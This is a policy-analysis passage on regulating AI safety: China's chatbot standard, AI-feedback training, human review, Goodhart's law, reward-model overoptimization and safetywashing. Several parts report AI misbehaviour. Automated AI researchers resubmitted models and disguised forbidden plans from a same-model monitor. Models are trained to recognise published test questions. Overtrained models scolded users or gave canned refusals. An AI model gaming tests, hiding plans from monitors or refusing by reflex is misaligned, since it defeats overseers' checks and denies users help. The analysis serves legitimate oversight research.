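If software judged a second, independent sample equally well, the first figure would fall only to about 98 percent. The sampling is therefore sound, and a model that is much worse than the limit will rarely pass by luck. The 8 percent model passes because the limit allows one bad answer in ten. Ordinary users would see bad answers much less often, since most of them don't ask about subversion or slander. Someone looking for harmful material would need only about a dozen attempts to find some.

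The 90 percent threshold also applies to the average over all 31 risks, with no minimum for any single risk. The service standard requires at least 50 questions for each risk in the political and discrimination groups but only 20 for each of the others. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the seven risks to other people's rights, which include privacy, defamation and danger to people's health, could account for 140, or 7 percent. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 140 would still score 93 percent if it answered everything else well.

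Political content gets much closer attention. The refusal bank and the keyword library need to cover only the political and discrimination groups. The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 terms and be updated weekly.

### What an inspector looks at

Companies, officials, and outside evaluators can all use the same assessment methods, which for annotation consist mostly of reading documents. Under the service standard, the inspector reads the company's rules for annotators, its training and exam records, and at least ten sets of task records to see whether different people did the labeling and the review. The inspector then checks that every safety item has a record of human approval. This part of the assessment has no step for checking whether reviewers were right to approve those items.

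The annotation standard goes a little further and has evaluators look for risky content in the answers that annotators marked as good. It doesn't specify how many answers to examine. The service standard also has inspectors interview the person in charge of intellectual property and the staff who monitor the service, but not the annotators.

The labeling rules should cover all 31 risks, and an inspector may check whether they do, but a company can still pass if its rules omit some of them. TC260's 2024 document required full coverage.

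The inspection of the training data and the finished model is more demanding. People examine at least 4,000 training examples of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be free of illegal or harmful content. Then they test the model on the question banks. A company with perfect annotation records and a badly behaved model would fail this inspection, but it would pass under the hypothetical law that defined alignment as RLHF.

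### Companies that write their own exam

These output tests would be more convincing if someone other than the company wrote the questions. The service standard describes building the question banks as preparation for the assessment, which the company normally carries out itself. It also suggests that companies use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it doesn't require them to keep training questions separate from assessment questions. The standard therefore describes as good practice much of what Company B did when it trained its chatbot to recognize 1,000 published questions.

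Monthly updates to the question bank only partly address the risk that a model memorizes the test, because the company writes the new questions too. Government testing is a stronger remedy, since a model that has learned only its developer's questions may fail if officials ask their own. The regulator has also asked for far more questions than the written minimum of 2,000, which makes memorization less likely. According to the Journal's report of July 2024, as quoted by Language Log, companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions and submit another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer.

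TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a report by the Journal that agencies similar to test-prep services help companies train their chatbots to pass the safety exam. This is the most direct sign of checkbox compliance in the Chinese case, but it is fairly weak because some test preparation teaches the subject. An agency that shows a small company how to remove discriminatory answers, for example, has done something useful. The report gives no figures on how the clients' chatbots perform on questions they have never seen, which would help show whether the preparation improves their answers in general or only their exam results.

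The companies that take the test also helped design it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax are among the drafting organizations of the service standard, along with universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the police ministry. *China is worried AI threatens party rule—and is trying to tame it* (Woo, 2025) also reports that Beijing worked on the rules with AI companies before formalizing them. Developers know best which tests are feasible, and a standard written without them might have included impossible requirements, but they also have an interest in limits that their models already meet. The standard contains no explanation for the choice of 90 percent, so outsiders can't tell whether feasibility or the companies' interests mattered more.

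### Success at censorship, and risks that are not on the list

Whether the standard works depends on which of its aims it is judged against, and one of those aims is political censorship. In its introduction to the May 2024 draft of the service standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), CSET judged that the draft's main purpose was to stop content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET's examples include hate speech and defamation, which many governments restrict, and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

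There is some evidence that Chinese models do what the authorities want on political topics. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* looked at R1-0528, a model that DeepSeek released on May 28, 2025, and cited data from SpeechMap.ai, a nonprofit that tests how models handle sensitive subjects. R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then. It consistently answered questions about politically sensitive issues, especially those involving China, with template responses in the style of state media.

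DeepSeek released this model a month after the agency issued the service standard but five months before the standard took effect, so the result can't be credited to the final text. TC260's 2024 document was already in use and also included a refusal test. DeepSeek may also have tightened the model's restrictions for other reasons, including direct instructions from officials.

The template answers also suggest that the limit on refusals is a weak safeguard for users who want information. The service standard requires models to answer nearly all ordinary questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. Reciting the official position counts as an answer, so a model can stay under the 5 percent limit without telling the user anything of substance. The authorities may be happy with that outcome.

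Other dangers are missing from the list altogether. TC260's 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also warned that people might use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The service standard omits that passage, and none of its 31 risk types names these dangers. A company could put a question about nerve agents under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, but the standard doesn't require this.

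The tests also consist of questions and answers. The service standard tells companies to look for hidden backdoors in a model and to watch for malicious inputs, but it has no test of what a model does when it can browse the web, run code or send email. Company A's 1,000 questions had the same problem.

This affects how to interpret foreign tests of Chinese models. If an American laboratory finds that a Chinese model readily writes malware, it has found a gap in the rules, and the developer may have complied with them fully and in good faith. To demonstrate checkbox compliance, a tester would have to reword questions about the 31 risks, put them to a model that had passed, and count the unacceptable answers. If many of its answers on discrimination or privacy were unacceptable, the model would fail by the standard's own measure.

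### The case for the Chinese approach

Defenders of the service standard can point to several features that the hypothetical laws lacked, including a limit on refusals. A chatbot that refused every question would fail the standard, though it would pass a test that only counts dangerous answers. Even if a model can meet the limit with template answers, it can't refuse to answer whenever a user mentions Chinese history.

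The standard also requires companies to update their keywords weekly and their questions monthly. A company with a year-old question bank is therefore out of compliance, whereas the American inspectors who had to "poke and sniff" carcasses were doing what the law required.

The authorities have revised the text quickly. TC260 released its technical document on February 29, 2024, and a draft of the national standard followed in May. The authorities issued the final version on April 25, 2025, 14 months after the technical document, which is less time than an ISO standard usually takes. They also changed the 30 percent figure in the companion standard to 3 percent before it took effect.

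The rapid revisions have mostly changed details, however. The 2024 document and the 2025 standard both list 31 types of risk, but the 2025 standard drops the earlier warning about deception and self-replication. The monthly updates don't fix this, because a company can replace all 2,000 questions every month without ever adding one about an AI agent that deceives its user.

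## Requiring human reviewers when models are trained on AI feedback

China's service standard requires a person to approve every safety item in a company's annotated data, even when software produced the label. A legislature elsewhere might want a similar rule for AI feedback. The rule's protection would depend on where in the process the reviewer works and whether they can recognize a bad judgment.

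### How a model learns from another model's judgments

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described the best-known version of this training, which they developed at Anthropic. They began with a model that RLHF had made helpful, but that would also help with harmful requests. They wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm and then went through four steps:

1. The model answered a prompt designed to draw out bad behavior, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers asked it to criticize its own answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and then to rewrite the answer. They collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts.
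2. They trained a second model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
3. The second model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judging model compared them according to one principle. One principle asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judging model gave each answer a probability, such as 0.8 and 0.2, so a close call counted for less than a clear one.
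4. A reward model learned from these 182,831 comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then worked as it does in RLHF.

People still wrote the principles and 42,496 of the prompts, and made all the judgments about helpfulness, but they no longer judged which answers were harmful. Crowd workers who tested the resulting model found it less harmful than models trained with RLHF, and it almost never dodged a question.

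Too much of this training, however, made the model scold users or add stock reassurances, such as telling them they were valued, to most of its answers to hostile prompts. A reviewer who approved comparisons one at a time might have missed this, because a single kind sentence looks harmless, but anyone who read 50 answers in a row would notice the pattern. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

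They did not directly compare human and AI feedback as training methods. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did so at Google. They trained some models on human comparisons and others on comparisons made by a larger model, which judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, because models can favor an answer for its position. Human evaluators then assessed the results:

| Human evaluators' assessment | Trained on human feedback | Trained on AI feedback |
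|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the starting model, summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Preferred to the starting model, helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They found that combining the two kinds of feedback was no better than using human feedback alone, which is weak evidence against a law requiring developers to include some human comparisons. But the tasks were short summaries and conversations, which people can judge fairly well, so the experiment doesn't measure how good AI judges are at tasks that people judge poorly.

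### What developers do now

AI feedback has since spread beyond comparing pairs of answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers also use AI judges to evaluate finished models and to score answers against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two main forms of supervision for tasks where a program can't check the answer.

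*Rubricon* (2026) shows how little human judgment training may involve. The researchers trained a model on 1,204 health prompts, using a second model to score its answers against automatically generated rubrics. They then tested it on 500 other prompts with rubrics written by experts, but the same second model scored the answers. If that model consistently misreads a certain kind of answer, it would distort the training and test scores in the same direction.

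Commercial developers use a mixture of human and AI feedback. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and explained that Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible answers. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material and says the company still pays crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 mentions both synthetic text and preference data. The Opus 4.8 system card's short section on crowd workers doesn't give the number of judgments they make, which an inspector enforcing a human-review law would need to know first.

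### Where a law could require a person

"Human review" could mean at least five different jobs:

| Job | What the person does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the principles | Decides what the judging model should reward | The model misapplies a good principle |
| Judging each item | Approves or corrects every AI judgment | The person agrees with a mistake they can't see |
| Checking samples | Examines a random share and sends faulty work back | Rare errors stay in the data |
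| Approving release | Decides whether the finished model is safe enough | The tests miss the failure, or a deadline wins |
| Supervising use | Watches the system at work and overrides it | The person defers to the system, or acts too late |

The best-known legal rule on human oversight, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, covers only the last of these. It applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.

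Article 14 does not require a person to judge the examples that trained the system. A company could train its hiring software entirely on AI feedback and still comply with this article, as long as the recruiter could understand and override the result. A legislature that wants people involved in training would have to write a different rule.

### What it costs to check a million judgments

Suppose an AI system has made one million comparisons, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each:

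1,000,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 33,333 hours

33,333 hours ÷ 1,800 hours per working year ≈ 18.5 working years

A random sample of 1 percent, or 10,000 comparisons, would take about 333 hours, which is a little over two months for one person.

If the AI system got 5 percent of the comparisons wrong and reviewers recognized every error, a full review would correct 50,000 errors. Reviewing the sample would find about 500 and estimate the error rate to within roughly half a percentage point. The other 49,500 or so would remain, but the developer would know what kind they are. It could then rewrite the principle behind them and have the AI system judge the whole set again, for far less than it would cost to pay people to fix each item.

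Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If the million comparisons include k bad ones of a particular kind, the chance that a 1 percent sample contains at least one is about 1 − 0.99^k:

| Bad items of one kind | Chance that the sample contains any |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

A hundred comparisons that reward instructions for making a nerve agent could matter more than 50,000 that reward clumsy prose. It therefore makes sense for people to check every item on the most dangerous subjects and a sample of the rest. The Chinese standard divides the work similarly, though its list of dangerous subjects is a poor one to copy.

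Neither kind of check catches errors that the reviewer can't recognize. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, people accepted at least 65 percent of the wrong answers that models gave after RLHF. If reviewers did as badly here, even a full review would miss more than 32,000 of the 50,000 errors.

Nineteen people could finish a full review in a year, and a company that trains frontier models can afford to pay them. The delay is a greater problem, because a developer may want to change its principles and judge everything again next week. Some methods also produce no list of comparisons to review. Lee and colleagues tested a version in which the judging model scores each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. People liked the results at least as much as those of the ordinary method. A law that required a person to approve each judgment would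 make this version nearly impossible to use, for reasons unrelated to safety.

### What a person adds

The best argument for human reviewers is that a judging model may share the errors of the model it trains. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the two started as the same model. If a model mistakes flattery for helpfulness, its judgments will reinforce flattery, and a second copy asked to check its work will probably approve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey separate from the textbook, treats as central to AI feedback the questions of how closely the AI's judgments match human ones and how any bias in them affects later training.

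When a second reviewer checks a judging model's work, independence can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the model misses 10 percent of bad answers and a person misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2 percent of bad answers get past both. If the second reviewer is instead a copy of the model with identical blind spots, 10 percent still get through, even though the copy is more accurate than the person. But people lose some of this independence if they see the AI's verdict first, and training can also produce answers that mislead people in particular.

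Human review can also make someone answerable for a decision. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, a named employee should be able to explain why the company rewarded answers like that. Bai and colleagues themselves warned that AI supervision automates decisions and may obscure them. They also pointed out that human labels are hardly transparent, since nobody can read tens of thousands of them and summarize what they taught the model; a page of principles is much easier to examine.

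Legitimacy is a separate concern, because these principles affect millions of people who had no say in them. Kolt and colleagues object that the choice of principles is often opaque, with too little public input or scrutiny. Bai and colleagues conceded that they had chosen theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group should redo them. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on its 2026 constitution, but it still decided what to adopt. Hiring thousands of contractors to approve comparisons would not answer this complaint, since they would be applying the company's principles. A law meant to address legitimacy should involve the public when the company writes those principles.

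### Where people are poor judges

Human judgments also depend on the raters' instructions, as they did for InstructGPT. In Anthropic's work before *Constitutional AI*, crowd workers chose the less harmful of two answers, which probably favored evasive ones. The resulting model often gave canned refusals. When Bai and colleagues later told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an equally harmless evasive one, the same kind of model scored worse than before.

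People can't judge the results of some work at all, or can't do so in a reasonable time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published by Anthropic in August 2026, shows what AI systems can do without such judgments, provided there is a good test. Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score on three to five safety benchmarks and tried again. They could all see one another's results.

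Chen and colleagues took several precautions. The automated researchers never saw the benchmark questions and were not allowed to copy behavior from a stronger model. An AI monitor read their code before each run. A separate check rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in math, general knowledge or following instructions. The team also kept another benchmark hidden to test whether the improvement carried over.

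It did for all ten failures. Anthropic reports in its own summary that the methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On deception, the automated researchers averaged 85 percent, while proposals from six experienced human researchers averaged 20 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is lopsided, because the humans had up to eight hours and a single attempt, while the automated figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from did not change how well they did.

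This weakens the case for requiring a person at every step, but people still chose the failures and set the rules, and success was defined by benchmarks. Without a benchmark, an automated researcher has nothing to improve against. The qualifier "well-characterized" therefore matters, but it is missing from the title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

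The study also used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, as both the automated researcher and the monitor that checked it for cheating. The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of a better score by chance. In eight runs, the researcher tried to disguise a forbidden plan. These counts include only cheating that the model can recognize in its own work. Human reviewers could check for missed cases by auditing a random sample of the other 1,562 runs.

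In a second experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples. One person spending two minutes on each could read them all in 80 hours, so people can sometimes still review training data when its design is automated. However, the result covers only the ten failures, and a reader might not be able to predict how the examples would affect the model.

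### Oversight that doesn't protect anyone

Governments have more experience with human oversight of systems in use, and much of it is discouraging. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and related documents and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies therefore make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because people assume that someone will catch the mistakes.

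Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. People fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. When police in London used live facial recognition, they judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. The bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations of that output can make the bias worse by increasing people's trust in wrong recommendations.

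Overruling the software more often doesn't solve the problem either. American judges regularly override software that estimates a defendant's risk, often to detain people it recommended releasing. In several studies that Green cites, judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green also describes how oversight can shift blame from an agency's leaders to its frontline employees. The leaders choose the system, but an employee who makes the final decision looks responsible for the error. The same could happen to a contractor who approves 200 comparisons a day under rules someone else wrote. The accountability argument for human review only works if the person who signs off has real control over the result.

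His evidence comes from officials who make decisions about individual people, so it applies only partly to the review of training data. A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict and clicks "approve" is in much the same position as the London police. But reviewers of training data don't have to decide on the spot, as an officer facing a possible match does. A developer can therefore hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has chosen, give the same item to two people, or mix in items with known answers.

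### What reviewers would need

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these policies require a human reviewer without ensuring that the reviewer can do the job. The EU AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A rule for AI feedback could be more specific about all three and, like TC260's 2024 document, also cover the time reviewers are given.

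How much time a reviewer needs depends on the material. Two minutes may be enough to decide whether a chatbot should have refused a request, but not to find a hidden fault in a long program. Training should mean knowledge of the subject, such as a doctor's when reviewing medical answers, because general warnings about automation bias do little. Reviewers also need authority over more than single items, so that one who finds the same mistake 40 times can stop the training run or have the principle rewritten.

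These conditions still don't guarantee good review. Judges have ample training and authority, yet they often make worse decisions by overriding the software. But Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. So human oversight can work in some places, but it is hard to tell which ones from the job description.

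Green's proposal deals with this uncertainty by requiring evidence first. Before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, show that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. For AI feedback, the second requirement would mean that developers have to test reviewers on realistic comparisons with known errors before relying on them. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, hiring more of them won't help much, and the developer should have to find another check.

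## How measures of human review lose their meaning once they are required

Green's proposal calls for proof that human oversight works, and a regulator who can't watch thousands of reviewers would probably ask for figures. Companies already collect many such figures for their own use. If annotators often disagree, for example, the company may need to rewrite its instructions. But once a law requires a certain value, the company also has a reason to improve the number in the cheapest way.

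### Six figures a regulator could demand

| Figure | How a company can meet it without better oversight | Trace this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | Add easy or nearly identical items | Repetitive prompts, few subjects |
| Share of human-made data | Count an AI draft as human once a person clicks "accept" | Text pasted in one piece, similar wording from different people |
| Agreement between annotators | Remove disputed items, or let annotators see each other's answers | Gaps in the item numbers, fewer items on difficult subjects |
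| Time per item | Block the "next" button until the minimum has passed | Times that bunch just above the minimum |
| Rate of overruled AI decisions | Give reviewers a quota | Overrulings on trivial points, often late in a shift |
| Pass rate in a sample | Correct the sampled items before the official check | Late edits to those items, and a lower rate when an outsider draws a new sample |

Most of these tactics don't require anyone to forge a record, and the traces survive only if the company keeps raw records, such as discarded items and the time of each edit. If a rule requires only the final percentage, an inspector has nothing to compare it with.

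It is also unclear to everyone what the rate of overruled decisions should be. Reviewers will overrule 2.5 percent of an AI system's judgments if it gets 5 percent wrong and they catch half of the errors, or if it gets 2.5 percent wrong and they catch every error.

### Reaching 95 percent agreement

Suppose that 80 percent of a company's items are easy, and its annotators agree on them 97 percent of the time. The other 20 percent are hard, such as a question about drug doses that could come from a nurse or from someone in danger. On these, the annotators agree 75 percent of the time:

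0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 75% = 92.6%

Now a rule demands 95 percent. The company has several ways to get there:

| What it does to every 100 items | Easy items | Hard items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 92.6% |
| Drops every hard item | 80 | 0 | 97% |
| Drops 12 hard items | 80 | 8 | 95% |
| Adds 120 easy items | 200 | 20 | 95% |
| Improves its instructions until agreement on hard items reaches 87% | 80 | 20 | 95% |

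Only the last option improves the review, and it may be impossible if the annotators disagree for good reasons. Dropping every hard item takes the least work and gives the best score, but it removes the cases that most needed human judgment. Adding easy items is harder to object to, because no items are removed and the number of labels more than doubles.

A company can also come to favor easy test items without meaning to cheat. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people who label text with AI help, the four test questions for annotators came from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. Such questions are a sensible way to find people who haven't understood the task, but as a legally required exam they would show very little about how annotators handle the hard fifth of items.

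### Human labels that came from a machine

A company can report in good faith that its dataset is entirely human-made and be wrong, because its contractors may be using AI without telling it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

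Newer figures vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Its detection methods flagged 8 percent of respondents on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8 percent of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

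The samples had only 50 and 49 people, and all of these figures concern survey answers or other written text. They don't show how often annotators let a model choose the better of two answers, which would be harder to detect because the annotator submits only a click. But on both platforms, the study accepted only people with an approval rate above 98 percent. A regulator might well have chosen that threshold as a sign of quality, and on Mechanical Turk it didn't keep out the people the study flagged.

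If an annotator copies an AI system's choice, the company no longer gets an independent judgment, though its records still label the choice as human.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

These tactics fail in different ways, and so they need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

The regressional version needs no bad behavior at all. Any imperfect measure combines the true value with some error, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the measure is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero, then:

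expected true value = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(noise))

Here var is the variance, which measures how spread out values are. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the true value, the multiplier is 0.8, so a company that scores 10 points above average is probably about 8 points above it. If the two variances are equal, the multiplier is 0.5 and the company is probably 5 points above average. The score exaggerates the company's lead, but a higher score is still evidence of a better company.

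That reassuring result depends on the noise being independent, and a legal requirement gives companies a reason to break that assumption. Those with the worst review have the most to gain from inflating their figures. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the multiplier when the two are related, with c as their covariance:

(var(value) + c) / (var(value) + var(noise) + 2c)

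They assume that the true value varies more than the noise, which keeps the multiplier positive. Otherwise, it can be negative. For example, if the true value has a variance of 1, the inflation has a variance of 9, and their covariance c is −2, the multiplier is −1/6. The true value for a company that scores 6 points above average would then probably be 1 point below average. Higher scores can therefore indicate worse review if companies differ more in how much they inflate the measure than in how well they review.

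The strength of the effect also depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed, but if very large errors are common enough, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Labels per day could behave like this. A fast, careful annotator may label 50% more items than average, while someone running a script labels 100 times the average, so most of the top scores would belong to people running scripts.

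In the extremal version of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. Between one and three minutes per item, extra time might well mean more careful review, but an average of 20 minutes is more likely to mean that reviewers left items open while they did something else.

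The causal version arises when someone changes the measure without changing what used to produce it. Good reviewers overrule an AI system because they have found its mistakes. Telling every reviewer to overrule 5 percent of decisions raises the override rate but doesn't help anyone find mistakes.

In the adversarial version, another party exploits the measure for its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they treat as possibly untrue, about a reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A company that needs its reviewers to overrule more AI decisions could similarly give them obvious errors to catch.

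### What happens when a model trains against a score

The best measurements of Goodhart's law in AI come from training language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the quality of a model's answers changes as it is trained harder to score well on an imperfect reward model. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of them.

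They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. With both, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. These curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

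The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. A larger a means a larger early gain, and a larger b means the gain erodes faster. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, and all the improvement is gone by d = 4.

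Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Under the hypothetical RLHF law, an inspector could confirm settings such as the penalty for drifting from the original model, but this penalty did not measurably improve the best available trade-off. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although this may depend on other training settings.

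The formula for regressional noise can't explain these curves, because under it the true value never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal version, in which training produces answers unlike those the proxy learned to score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference methods, which have no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

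Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much additional preference data helps. They used a far larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the gain by only about 40 percent, and doubling 300,000 would add less than 3 percent. If human labels behave similarly, a law that doubles the required number of labels would double the company's labeling bill for very little benefit.

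All of these experiments used a model in place of the human judge, so they leave out the errors people make when they approve something they don't actually want. Wen and colleagues later measured those errors.

### How a company differs from a training run

A training run and a company under a rule can both raise a score long after it has stopped tracking the goal. But a training algorithm keeps optimizing the score until someone stops it, while a company that needs 95 percent agreement gains little from 98 percent and will usually stop spending once it has a safe margin. The rule therefore puts less pressure on the measure than training does.

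In other respects, a company is more troublesome than an algorithm. Its managers know what the rule is for and where the inspector will look, and they can lobby for an easier target. Regulators should probably worry most about the adversarial version of Goodhart's law, in which someone deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this version, because their models were too weak to do that. But companies also have reasons to behave well that no algorithm has, including the risk of lawsuits, their reputation and employees who care about the result.

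The experiments therefore make it plausible that a required figure could do some good at first and harm later. But a legislator can't learn from them where the benefit would peak, and there is no agreed unit for measuring a company's "distance" from its earlier practices.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

A regulator could require a good score on a safety test instead of a review process. But the score could rise for reasons unrelated to safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in many popular safety benchmarks. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability into a single capability score, then calculated the correlation between how this score and each safety benchmark ranked up to 26 chat models. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable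 models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around restrictions | −31.4% |
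| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks track general ability or the computing power used in training. A developer could meet a required TruthfulQA score by building a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which they call safetywashing.

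Users benefit from truthful answers wherever they come from, but a law adds little if it requires an improvement that developers were going to make anyway for commercial reasons. The bigger model would probably also know more about biological weapons. A low correlation shows that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, but not that the benchmark is good.

Small choices in scoring can greatly change the result. Researchers can use either the Brier score or a calibration error to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while the calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation. Warnings from a test's creators don't always prevent misuse. Ren and colleagues report that developers, including Google DeepMind, have presented part of a bias test as a safety measure, although its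 creators included that part only for comparison.

The models in that study are old by now. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at four safety tests for AI agents, with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets:

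F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of records that really are unsafe. On R-Judge p is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results. All five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. A required F1 score would be just as easy to meet with human reviewers who flag everything.

Wang and colleagues also found that the link with ability depends on the metric. On R-Judge, scores on a test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with a measure that credits correct decisions about both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared. AgentHarm, another of the tests, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can appear cautious. These groups of models are small, and an apparent trade-off that Wang and colleagues saw among seven models vanished when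 they looked at 18.

### Cars that recognized the test

Diesel emissions testing provides a well-measured case outside AI. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. Two of them, both Volkswagens, met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software could detect the official test, and it later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

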